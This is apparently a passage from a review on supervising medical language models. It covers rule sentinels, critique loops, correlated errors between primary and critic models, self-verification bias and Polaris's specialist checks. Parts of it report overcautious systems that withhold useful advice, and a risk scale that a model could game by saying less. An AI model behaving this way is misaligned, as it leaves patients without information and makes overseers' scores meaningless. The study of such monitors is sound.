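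Wu and colleagues also conclude that repair conversion predicts how safe a model will be without handoff. Llama 8B does not fit this pattern. On the synthetic set, its conversion rate was 95.5%, the same as Sonnet's, yet 34.5% of its answers counted as violations with handoff off. The sentinel had blocked 69 of the 200 answers, the same 34.5%. Only the patient-identity rule blocks an answer without trying a repair, so the conversion rate does not include those cases. A hospital comparing models would need to know both how often repairs work and how often the sentinel blocks an answer outright.

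### Hospital cases, fine-tuning and an outside benchmark

The researchers then ran a larger test with 2,935 scenarios built from 645 patient encounters at Emory University Hospital, Grady Memorial Hospital and University of Colorado Hospital. Without a supervisor, the larger Llama 3.1 70B model broke the rules in 24.9% of cases. With repairs and handoff on, its deploy rate fell to zero, and the sentinel withheld 20 answers per 1,000. With handoff off, its deploy rate was 2.4%. The 8B model's deploy rate was also zero with handoff on, but the sentinel withheld about 640 of its answers per 1,000.

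There were no violations in 2,935 cases, but the cases are not independent because each encounter supplied between four and five of them on average. If they were independent, the rule of three would put the true violation rate below about 0.1%. Counting encounters instead gives a more cautious limit of about 0.5%. The deploy rate also stayed at zero when the researchers removed key clinical data or added language in which a clinician seemed to override the rules.

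Hospitals often fine-tune open models before using them, so the researchers checked whether this would stop the sentinel from working. They fine-tuned Llama 8B on examples of safety cards and tested it on three benchmarks. Without supervision, its violation rate rose on all three, in one case from 12.7% to 51%. With the sentinel and handoff on, the rate never exceeded 0.3%. The fine-tuned model had started producing invalid cards, although Wu and colleagues say its clinical reasoning remained intact. Training on another 400 examples in the correct format lowered the unsupervised rates to between 1.5% and 7.1%, lower than before any fine-tuning.

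This is weak evidence about patient safety, because patients never see the card and the first gate is designed to catch a malformed one. But it does show that a routine model update could suddenly send clinicians many more handoffs, even if the medical advice had not become worse.

The researchers also tested the system on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. With the sentinel and handoff on, neither the original Llama 8B nor a fine-tuned version had any deploy violations, but the sentinel allowed only 9.8% of the original model's answers and 64.3% of the fine-tuned model's. Scores on the HealthBench criteria were between 0.02 and 0.07 out of 1, which the researchers attribute to the small primary model. A system can therefore have no violations and still be almost useless to the person asking.

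Adding a learned critic, a statistical model that estimated each output's risk and sorted outputs before repair, did not help. Its AUC was 0.632, below the researchers' target of 0.70. This means it would score an unsafe output as riskier than a safe one only about 63% of the time.

The critic's risk estimates were roughly right on average, but they barely distinguished one output from another. Their mean squared error was 0.125. Giving every output a risk of 15.5%, the approximate share of training records that were unsafe, would have produced an error of about 0.131 if the test records had a similar share. The critic was a logistic regression, a very simple learned model, so this result is weak evidence about critics built from language models.

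### What a physician found in the allowed answers

The sentinel's rules both filter the answers and define what counts as a violation, so a low violation rate mainly shows that the filter works as designed. The results for particular kinds of harm are also easy to misread. Without supervision, Llama 8B broke a rule in 92% of the synthetic scenarios about demographic bias, but this figure doesn't measure bias, because no rule compares the advice given to different groups of patients. Most of the model's recorded breaches across the synthetic set (115 of 136) concerned tools.

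One emergency physician reviewed 50 outputs from the Llama 70B hospital test without knowing the sentinel's verdicts. The physician rated 5 of the 30 allowed answers as potentially harmful, 2 of them at the highest severity level. All 5 contained clinical reasoning errors, including a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug recommendation.

Five out of 30 is 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.3% to 33.6%. The sentinel allowed 98% of answers in that test, so if the sample was typical, about 70 to 330 of every 1,000 users would have received a potentially harmful answer, even though the deploy violation rate was zero.

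The other 20 outputs came from cases the sentinel had blocked or escalated. The physician rated none of them harmful but found that all lacked critical information. This was expected, because the physician saw only the fixed message and not the answer it had replaced. The review therefore cannot show how many of the withheld answers were unsafe, or estimate the sentinel's sensitivity or false alarm rate for clinical harm. Because only one physician rated the outputs, it also cannot show whether others would have agreed.

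Wu and colleagues reply that the sentinel is a safeguard and does not judge clinical reasoning. They say an answer must pass the rules to be safe, but can pass them and still be clinically wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the rules, but it undercuts another of their conclusions. They describe use without handoff as viable for models whose repairs usually succeed, including Llama 70B, the model that gave the five potentially harmful answers, though they add that the test without handoff was an engineering experiment and not a plan for immediate use.

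### Rules with more clinical content

Developers can write rules that address clinical judgment more directly, but a person or software then has to establish the clinical facts. The mental-health rules in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* require a reply to include a crisis resource when the user's message suggests a crisis or self-harm. They also require a referral when the problem is at least moderately severe, and they forbid dosing instructions for any medicine the reply names. Software checked the rules for consistency across all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. But a language model still has to determine 15 of the 16 facts from the conversation. Simple text matching determines the other one, which is whether the reply contains the US crisis or emergency number.

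The researchers compared these rules with the same language model acting as a judge. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, the judge wrongly called for one to be added to 55. The rules avoid this mistake by using a text match to check for a resource. When the researchers asked the model only whether a resource was present, it answered correctly for 54 of those 55 replies. The rules were worse than the judge at deciding when a crisis resource was needed. Among 81 messages for which the clinicians saw no violation, the rules raised a false alarm on 39 (48.1%) and the judge on 23 (28.4%). Each missed 2 of 13 real violations.

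Much of the over-caution arises because the system assumes the most dangerous possibility whenever the model cannot determine a fact. The researchers tested the system on replies to 500 borderline health questions, each judged harmless by at least four of seven safety models. After they revised the rules and reworded the questions used to extract the facts, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%. Applying the revised rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes, so the rewording caused almost all of the increase. The revised system left only 56 replies unchanged and added a referral to another 364. The researchers conclude that the system is not ready for users, but they could trace the extra blocks to particular facts, which would be much harder with a judge that gives only an overall verdict.

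Fixed rules are more reliable when they can compare two texts directly. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects, in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*. They fine-tuned a language model to turn Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English case narratives. A false drug name could lead investigators to examine the wrong medicine, so they treated invented names as "never events", errors that safeguards should always prevent.

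The main rule searches the Japanese report and the English narrative for drug names, using a company dictionary that links brand names to generic ones. If a drug appears in only one of the texts, the system takes the case out of normal processing for correction or review. This check requires no judgment about what the drug does, because the original report shows which names should appear.

Experts reviewed 210 of the model's narratives, and the researchers tested the rule on a random sample of 20, where it caught every drug name the experts had marked as invented. Twenty cases are too few to support Hakim and colleagues' description of their guardrails as eliminating key errors. Even if each case had contained one invented name, the true miss rate could be as high as 15% under the statistical rule of three. GSK, the drug company that supplied the reports, paid for the study and employs most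 of the researchers.

The rule also missed some misspelled drug names, because a correct spelling elsewhere in the narrative was enough to produce a match. A similar check for side effects had the opposite problem, failing to match many terms even in the human reference translations, possibly because names for side effects contain more ordinary words.

Two other checks estimated uncertainty instead of applying a fixed match. The first measured how much an incoming document differed from past reports, and separated genuine reports from unrelated documents with an AUC of 0.80. The second highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high, so that reviewers could check them first. But average uncertainty was higher in the clinically accurate narratives than in the inaccurate ones, so reviewers who started with the most uncertain narratives would have tended to see the accurate ones first.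 The experts judged only 73 of the 210 narratives clinically accurate. They found wrong dates or times in 135, an error that a drug-name check cannot catch.

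## Can one language model reliably correct another?

A second language model, or critic, can remove many of the errors in a medical answer, but it misses some and introduces others. Developers use a critic because it can judge the clinical content of a draft and explain what is wrong with it, which a fixed rule cannot do. The primary model then rewrites the draft until the critic accepts it. Most published results for these loops rely on the critic's own scores, so they show only that the critic accepted the answer, which may still be unsafe.

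### How a critique loop works

1. The primary model drafts an answer.
2. The critic scores the draft on one or more scales.
3. If every score meets its threshold, the system sends the draft to the user.
4. If not, the critic writes down what is wrong and the primary model rewrites the draft.
5. The system goes back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds it gives up, and either blocks the answer or hands the case to a clinician.

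The critic is usually a language model because it has to write feedback. A simple statistical critic, like the weak one Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran tried alongside their sentinel, can only produce a score.

Suppose the woman with kidney disease asks about ibuprofen for her sore back, and the critic has access to her record. The critic scores each draft from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical), once for clinical safety and once for factual accuracy, and a draft passes only if both scores are 2 or lower. The first draft recommends 400 mg three times a day. The critic gives it 4 for safety and 2 for accuracy, and writes that she has stage 3 kidney disease and takes an ACE inhibitor, so the answer should tell her to avoid ibuprofen.

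The second draft tells her to avoid ibuprofen and take naproxen, "which is gentler on the kidneys". Naproxen belongs to the same class of painkillers and carries the same risk, so the rewrite is still dangerous. The critic scores it 4 on both scales and explains why. The third draft advises against both drugs and suggests asking a pharmacist whether paracetamol would suit her. The critic scores this draft 2 and 1, and the system sends it.

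The critic could still miss an omission. The final answer doesn't mention that back pain with numbness around the groin or difficulty passing urine can mean pressure on the spinal nerves, which is an emergency.

Releasing the first draft that the critic accepts is also risky, because each rewrite gives a dangerous answer another chance to get through. If the critic has a 10% chance of missing the danger on each check, independently of the others, and rewriting never removes it, 41% of dangerous answers will pass within five checks (1 − 0.9^5). Rewriting usually helps, so the real figure should be lower. But even a loop that nearly always ends in acceptance may release many unsafe answers.

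### Three medical systems and their graders

*CareGuardAI* scores safety and hallucination separately, because an accurate answer can still be dangerous and a cautious one can be false. A small model, Phi-3.5, first sorts the patient's question by type of risk, generates questions about missing facts such as pregnancy, and gives the primary model instructions, for example not to prescribe. The primary model, GPT-4o-mini, then writes a draft. Two Llama 3.1 8B critics score the draft from 1 to 5, one for safety and one for hallucination, with lower scores being better. The system releases the draft if both scores are 2 or lower and allows up to three rounds.

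In the main result, GPT-4o-mini's safety violations fell from 19.7% to 2.8% on 466 deliberately difficult patient questions after it received the instructions. The critics played no part in either figure, so the result is evidence for better prompting but does not test critique.

The critique loop sent only about seven answers back for rewriting across three test sets with 1,116 questions. The system's own critics rated 98.7% to 99.8% of the full system's answers "deployable", meaning a score of 2 or lower, compared with 60% to 86.7% of answers from GPT-4o-mini alone. For the full system, this rate is just the share of answers it did not block. No clinician graded the answers. In a separate test, the hallucination critic told true answers from false ones with an AUC of only 0.77.

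The researchers also tested the system on a 200-question hallucination benchmark, removing one component at a time. Without the safety critic, 60.5% of answers needed rewriting, but with both critics only 0.5% did. These figures are hard to reconcile because an extra critic can only add reasons to send a draft back.

The published rewrites also show that a loop can make answers less useful. When a parent asked what to give a child with a fever, the unsafe draft listed doses of two drugs. The rewrite said that fever can be concerning, that over-the-counter medicines may help, and that the parent should consult a professional. The safety score improved from 4 to 2, but the rewrite gave the parent very little information. The researchers acknowledge that the system may be too cautious with low-risk questions.

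The loop had a much larger effect in *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026). The study tested two primary models: DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model, and Med-PaLM, Google's medical model. One critic, Llama 3.1, scored violations of the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics from 0 to 9. The other, Phi-4, assigned a risk level from 1 to 5. A draft passed if both scores were 2 or lower, and the loop allowed up to five rounds.

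The 900 prompts, 100 for each principle, were designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers that passed rose from 28% on the first draft to 94.2% by the end for DeepSeek R1, and from 23% to 91.8% for Med-PaLM. Ethics violations fell by 89% and 85%, respectively. About nine in ten of the answers that began at risk level 3 or higher finished at level 1 or 2. The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. They include a finishing round for all 900 DeepSeek R1 answers, although 52 never passed, and they imply an average of 2.1 rounds instead of the reported 2.34.

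The grading in this study was not independent, because the critics that told the primary models what to change also measured how much the answers had improved. Ghafoor and colleagues accept that clinicians still need to validate those judgments. The risk scale makes the problem worse because it largely measures how much medical guidance an answer gives. Level 1 is for general information, level 4 for diagnoses or treatment suggestions that could cause harm, and level 5 for answers about life-threatening emergencies. On a literal reading, "call an ambulance now" would be rated riskier than a vague paragraph about chest pain, so a model can improve its score by saying less.

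The study also lacks a comparison in which the primary model sees the critics' criteria before it writes. In *CareGuardAI*, instructions given in advance removed most of the violations without any critique.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, modelled their system on how a hospital passes difficult cases from nurse to physician to specialist. One model decides what expertise a case needs, and another assigns up to three agents to tier 1, two to tier 2 and one to tier 3. Each agent is a general language model with a role described in its prompt. It reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and whether the case should go to a higher tier. The next tier can accept the case or return it with feedback. A final model combines all the opinions into a decision.

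This system reviews a case in layers and does not repeatedly rewrite a draft. In one example, a doctor who has prescribed the wrong medicine to a dialysis patient asks for a 50-word apology. A pharmacist agent rates the risk as high and passes the case up. The final model rates the risk as critical and recommends investigating the error, informing regulators and consulting lawyers.

The researchers compared the system with ten alternatives on five safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it came first on all five. Its lead ranged from 0.7 to 4.9 points on the four tests scored in percent, and on two of those it was smaller than the reported error margin. The largest lead with any model was 8.2 points, with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a test of realistic medical prompts meant to expose errors. An older Gemini model graded that test, so the grader and the system came from the same model family.

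Two of the benchmarks have answer keys, which avoids that problem. On one of them, medical triage, the system scored highest with all three models the researchers tried, by 1.8 to 4.9 points. But the right answer there is the option that matches a stated value, such as fairness or risk aversion, so the benchmark tests whether a system can follow an ethical instruction more than whether it can find a clinical error.

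The researchers also ran ablations, tests that remove or change one part of a system at a time:

- **Tiers:** The adaptive system scored over 3.2% higher than versions that put every agent in the same tier.
- **Removing agents:** Removing the tier 1 agents did the most damage and removing the tier 3 agent the least. Tier 1 has up to three agents and tier 3 only one, so this partly reflects how many agents were left.
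- **Model strength:** Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere. This makes sense, because a case that the first tier wrongly clears never reaches a better model.
- **Discussion:** Letting agents confer within and between tiers raised the average safety score from 4.81 to 4.93 on a five-point scale. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o did the grading.

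Six doctors also reviewed 20 triage cases. Their feedback raised the system's correct answers from 8 to 12, which is evidence that doctors can correct the models. When the doctors rated how well the system had handled the main safety risks, their ratings showed no agreement.

### How often a critic objects to a correct answer

A better test has people check the critic's objections. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) did this for 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into separate claims and compared each general medical claim with five passages retrieved from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini rejected, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran every question three times with each of four retrieval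 methods, producing 1,920 final answers.

They examined all 606 of the checker's first-round objections, and a practising internist confirmed the errors they judged to be real. Only 284 objections (47%) identified real errors. In 235 cases the checker was wrong because the claim agreed with the guidelines. The other 87 claims were correct according to another source or followed a different version of the guideline.

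False objections made some correct claims worse. The researchers grouped the 606 objections, many of them repeats, into 160 distinct claims. Of the 59 that were wrong, the loop cleanly corrected 38. Of the 75 correct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, rewriting turned 15 into errors and weakened another 17. Masimov and colleagues explain that the evidence cannot satisfy a mistaken objection, so the rewriting model may make a false change or weaken the claim until the checker stops objecting.

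Rewriting does more damage when most answers are already right. In the earlier clinic example, the supervisor correctly flags 180 unsafe answers in 10,000 and wrongly flags 490 safe ones. If rewriting worked as it did in the cardiology study, it would fix about 116 of the unsafe answers (180 × 38/59) and introduce errors into 98 of the safe ones (490 × 15/75). Not every new error would be dangerous, but the loop would achieve much less than the supervisor's 90% sensitivity suggests.

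Other kinds of repair can do even worse. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a small model trained to fix wrong solutions and leave correct ones alone. In one test it fixed 5 solutions and broke 26, lowering accuracy from 82.6% to 71.2%, because it had learned to solve each problem again instead of carefully editing the solution it was given.

The cardiology study reports that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. Those 32 answers contained 49 errors, 17 of which the correction step had introduced. But this count covers only claims that the checker was still rejecting when the loop ended. In a system with a handoff, a clinician would see the answers containing those claims, so the errors most likely to reach a patient are the ones the checker accepted.

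To estimate how many wrong claims the checker had accepted, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 452 wrong claims, or roughly one for every four answers. Since the checker caught 284, it would have found about 39% of all the wrong claims. The sample was small, so the true figure could be from about 23% to 75%. The accepted errors were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

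### Shared blind spots

A critic's value depends on how often it fails on the same answers as the primary model. If the primary model gets 5% of answers wrong and the critic misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of all answers reach users with an error. If the two models share blind spots and the critic misses 60%, the figure is 3%. The cardiology estimates are close to the second case, since about 5% of claims were wrong at the start and about 3% of all claims were wrong but accepted. Shared blind spots may not be the only reason. The checker was also a smaller model, and the retrieved passages may not always have contained the relevant threshold.

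Researchers measure shared errors by comparing how often two models succeed or fail together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure, called error consistency, is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the two models actually succeed or fail together on 92% of questions, κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. Both are then wrong on 6% of questions instead of 1%. Each model is still 90% accurate, but when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time.

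Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to use the probability that each model gives to every answer option and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers of 39 models. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 41% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 51%.

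Using a critic from another company reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved.

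Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong options seem plausible to anyone. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes in total, so a stronger critic can still be the better choice even if its remaining mistakes overlap more with the primary model's.

Those models are old by late-2026 standards, but the pattern persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models, some drawn from different model families, on clinical questions. Many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous, so a vote could not have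 exposed them.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct medical test of self-checking. They asked six small open models questions about medical images, then had each model check its own answers in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. They also had every model check wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient the checker was and how convincing the errors were, each model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own.

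When the models used their own verdicts as feedback for five turns, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers ended up correct, depending on the dataset. Between 67% and 96% were still wrong, but the checker had marked them correct. Larger models would probably do better, but these results are a warning for any hospital that plans to save money by using the same small model to write and check answers.

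### What reduces missed errors and bad corrections

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Reviews by different models therefore differ more, though the overlap is still large.

On medical image questions, *PROVE* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.821 when another model checked the answers and 0.726 when models checked their own. However, the outside checker was GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs, so much of the gain may come from using a stronger checker. A hospital choosing a checker should measure how many of its primary model's errors each candidate misses, because average accuracy does not show whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

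In the cardiology study, retrieval worked best when the researchers split the guidelines into small passages and searched only the relevant section. This raised the share of objections that were right from 44.7% to 50.6%, and the number of distinct errors caught from 42 to 47 out of 59. However, the researchers knew which section each question came from, which a working system would have to guess. They also did not test a checker without sources, so the study cannot show how much retrieval helps overall.

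A checker given the evidence may not use it. When Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one from another case, the checker still accepted 66% of the answers it had wrongly accepted before. Their remedy is to have the model record what it sees before it knows which answer it is checking. The model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. A new session then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and its recorded observation decides the verdict. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the proposed answer.

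Even this kind of check can do harm when errors are rare. An early version caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the correct ones. If 5% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, it would catch about 12 errors and reject about 115 correct answers.

Three of the six models in that study had medical training, and all three still favoured their own errors. Training can make a checker more accurate, as Khosravi and colleagues found with guardrails trained on patient profiles, but medical knowledge alone does not make it independent.

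A tool that checks facts, such as a drug dictionary or an exact comparison of patient identifiers, does not share a language model's misconceptions. The evidence in medicine that such tools help with correction is mostly indirect. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, a rule-based checker helped model judges detect planted faults, but this does not show whether a tool would also lead to better rewrites.

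Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 re-examine all 606 objections. It agreed with 383, of which 234 identified real errors. If the system had rewritten only the claims that both models rejected, 61% of the objections it acted on would have been right instead of 47%, but it would have ignored 50 real errors. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, so it was not an independent judge of them.

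Disagreement between the two models may be more useful as a reason to involve a clinician than as a correction. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first checker had accepted, and the internist found that three of those 11 were wrong. Two of 89 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 did not dispute were wrong. A clinician with time to check only a few claims would probably find more errors by starting with the disputed ones.

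## How do specialist models supervise a live call with a patient?

In Polaris, a telephone system for patients built by the US company Hippocratic AI, a primary model talks with the patient while specialist models look up information, such as the right entry in a drug table, when it is needed to correct the primary model. The company calls this group of models a constellation. Polaris handles tasks that don't involve diagnosis, such as checking on someone after a hospital stay or booking an appointment.

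*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, and *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth. Both report very low error rates, but nearly all the figures come from the company, and only a few separate the effect of the specialists from other improvements.

### One turn of the conversation

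When the patient stops speaking, speech recognition software turns the words into text. The published algorithm then runs through these steps:

1. The software writes a prompt for each specialist from the conversation so far and the current state, which includes the items still to cover in the call.
2. Each specialist returns a structured finding, a short list of named fields and values, such as a drug and whether the dose is too high.
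3. Ordinary program code reads these fields, updates the state and turns the findings into "tasks", which are short instructions for the primary model.
4. The code writes a new prompt for the primary model from the conversation, the updated state and the tasks.
5. The primary model writes its reply, the patient hears it, and the code adds it to the conversation that the specialists will read on the next turn.

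The specialist models supervise mainly by telling the primary model what its next reply should contain. Mukherjee and colleagues say the specialists both supply context and double-check what the primary model tells the patient, but in this algorithm they see an error only after the patient has heard it.

As printed, the algorithm waits for every specialist, but the 2024 paper describes both synchronous and asynchronous specialists. A synchronous specialist delays the reply. If a patient asks about visiting hours, for example, a small model first recognises a question about hospital policy, and the primary model waits while the system searches the hospital's documents. An asynchronous specialist works in the background, and the primary model uses its finding in a later turn. The 2024 system relied mostly on synchronous specialists. By 2026 the company also used slower background checks that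 could pause the system before a sensitive action.

If the primary model has just approved a dangerous dose, the patient may hang up before a specialist model's correction arrives. A late correction does little harm if the primary model has only left out a question about diet.

The privacy specialist avoids this problem by keeping medical details out of the primary model's prompt, so that the model has none to reveal before the person on the phone has given a matching name and date of birth. A separate component checks the answers against the protected database.

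### Three specialists in one call

Suppose Polaris phones the woman with kidney disease, who is at stage 3b according to her record. She says that her back is sore, that she has been taking 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day, and that her systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) was 190 this morning. The dose and the reading come from separate examples in the 2024 paper.

The medication specialist consists of two models. A detector identifies the drug and how she is using it, and an evaluator compares the dose with her record or with a physician-approved table. The table lists ibuprofen as unsuitable for stage 3b kidney disease, so the specialist creates a task for the primary model to advise against it. Her daily total of 4,800 mg also exceeds the 3,200 mg limit in the paper's example, so the specialist calls for escalation. If the system could not recognise the drug's name,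 the primary model would ask her to clarify it. If the drug were in neither her record nor the table, the primary model would tell her to consult a professional.

The laboratory specialist extracts the blood pressure reading, 190, and compares it with three ranges. The normal range is 90 to 120, so 190 is high. The plausible range is 60 to 250, so the specialist accepts the number; a reading of 500 would prompt a question about whether the patient had made a mistake. The third range sets the limits for involving a person, and 190 is outside it, so the escalation specialist has to evaluate the reading. The laboratory specialist can also compare a result with earlier ones and account for age, sex, medicines and recent meals.

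The escalation specialist has three models. A symptom detector checks every turn and has to distinguish a sore neck from a problem at work that is "a pain in the neck". When it finds a relevant symptom, the system adds a fixed set of questions to the primary model's prompt. For back pain, these might cover numbness around the groin and difficulty passing urine, the emergency signs that the rewritten ibuprofen answer in the previous section left out. A second model tracks the patient's answers, which may come over several turns. Once the second model has enough information, a third decides whether to transfer the call to a nurse.

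The fixed questions could help with omissions because they give the system a list to compare the conversation with, but they help only if the detector first recognises the symptom.

### Conflicts, false triggers and outdated instructions

The primary model now has to advise against ibuprofen, explain the blood pressure reading and connect the woman to a nurse in one short reply. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a simulated call. A patient reported a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and attributed it to miso soup. The laboratory specialist supplied the normal ranges and marked both numbers as high, and the escalation specialist instructed the primary model to say that it would inform the care team.

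The primary model prioritized escalation. It told the patient that salty food can raise blood pressure temporarily and that it would pass the reading on. It did not give the normal range or say how far above it the reading was. The researchers present this reply as safe and informative, but it shows that a correct finding may not reach the patient in full. The primary model learned from examples how to combine such instructions, and nothing in the published algorithm checks that it has followed them.

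False triggers add instructions that the primary model does not need. Suppose thirty specialists each read every turn and raise a false trigger 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, about 26% of turns will carry at least one unnecessary instruction (1 − 0.99^30), or about 16 turns in a 60-turn call. The real figure could be much lower because many specialists stay inactive unless their subject comes up. If the policy specialist's detector wrongly identifies a policy question, the search usually finds no document similar enough to use, so the primary model receives nothing.

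Instructions can also become outdated when the patient changes the subject. Polaris removes old tasks using simple rules, and if the patient speaks again while the models are working, it restarts the models with the new words included. Removing a task too early could lose a warning that the primary model had not yet delivered. The 2024 paper does not report how often this happens, or how often false triggers and conflicts affect a reply.

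The researchers also had to limit the authority of the checklist specialist, which tracks the completed parts of the call. At first, the call could get stuck when the primary model treated a discussion of diet as finished but the specialist did not. Now the primary model determines when to move on, and the specialist only records the change. This keeps the conversation going, but the specialist can no longer require the primary model to ask a question it skipped.

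Nurses who reviewed the 2024 Polaris system found that it sometimes replied incorrectly even when its reference tables were correct. When a simulated patient reported taking too much of an over-the-counter drug, Polaris responded correctly in 82% of cases, compared with 38% for GPT-4 working alone. For drugs unsuitable for the patient's condition, the figures were 89% and 56%. GPT-4 did slightly better at checking prescribed doses, with 97% compared with 94% for Polaris. These tests compared whole systems with different primary models, so they do not show how much the specialist models contributed.

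### From specialists to verifiers

By the fourth version, Polaris had more than thirty supervisor models. Some check for overdoses or decide when to escalate, while others handle identity checks or instructions about which medicines to stop before a procedure. Hippocratic AI uses the word "supervisor" broadly. *Polaris 5.0*, its 2026 product page for the next version, lists supervisors for building trust, pronouncing drug names and supporting sales representatives, so the number of supervisors is not a count of independent safety checks.

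The fourth version also has verifiers, which check what the system has done or is about to say. An online verifier works during the call, and an offline verifier works afterwards with the full transcript. For example, when a patient asks about an insurance policy, one verifier removes irrelevant passages from the search results. Another checks whether the remaining passages support the draft answer and sends it back for revision if they do not. This second check is closer to what "supervisor" usually means, since it examines the draft itself. Mukherjee and colleagues report that these checks reduced invented content to 0.01% in offline tests.

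The booking verifier guards against a simpler error, in which the system tells a patient it has booked an appointment when it has not. The verifier compares the agent's actions with the clinic's scheduling system and corrects any mismatch during the call. Across thousands of audited interactions, the rate of false bookings was 0.49% without the verifier and 0.13% with it, a reduction of about 73%.

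This is the clearest published evidence that one of Polaris's checks works, because the comparison concerns a single component. The verifier also checks appointments against the scheduling system's records instead of relying on another language model's opinion. But "thousands" is imprecise. In 5,000 interactions, the two rates would represent about 25 and 6 false bookings. The paper does not report whether the company randomly assigned calls to have the verifier on or off.

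According to the 2026 paper, offline verifiers caught the remaining false bookings within minutes, which gave staff time to call the patients back. Calling back works only if the patients answer. When Polaris phoned 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results at one health system, it connected with 45.6% of them. Patients who have just booked an appointment may be easier to reach, but a correction made during the call is still safer.

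The system uses a similar combination to fill in forms. During the call, an online model identifies which question the patient is answering and extracts a value. Afterwards, an offline process searches the whole transcript for answers, including any the patient gave before the question came up. A final step compares the two sets of answers and either chooses a value or leaves the field unresolved. For important details such as medicine names and phone numbers, the system asks the patient to confirm the value before saving it.

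The company tested form filling by having people check a random 2.5% of live calls in two periods in late 2025. They corrected 0.117% of fields in one period and 0.17% in the other. Because each call has many fields, the share of calls with at least one correction was higher, at 0.58% and 0.44%. In about 60% of the calls with errors, the problem came from another part of the system, such as misheard speech, and in 40% the form-filling model made the error.

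### The primary model alone and the full constellation

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the fourth version's primary model with the complete system. The table shows the error rates they report, with OpenAI's older GPT-4o as a baseline.

| Task | GPT-4o | Primary model alone | Full constellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Laboratory values and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
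| Escalation to a person | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Clarifying unclear speech | 24.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Filling in forms | 64.6% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

This comparison holds the primary model constant, so it should isolate the effect of the specialists and verifiers much better than a comparison between versions. If the specialists added no errors of their own, the results imply that they prevented 99.7% of the primary model's medication errors, 99.3% of its laboratory errors and 99.1% of its escalation errors. By contrast, the checker in Masimov and colleagues' cardiology study seems to have missed more than half of the wrong claims.

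Polaris's specialists have advantages over that checker. Each has a narrow task, and several can consult a patient's record or an approved table. But the paper doesn't report the number of calls or errors behind these comparisons, and supporting a rate as low as 0.01% requires tens of thousands of relevant cases.

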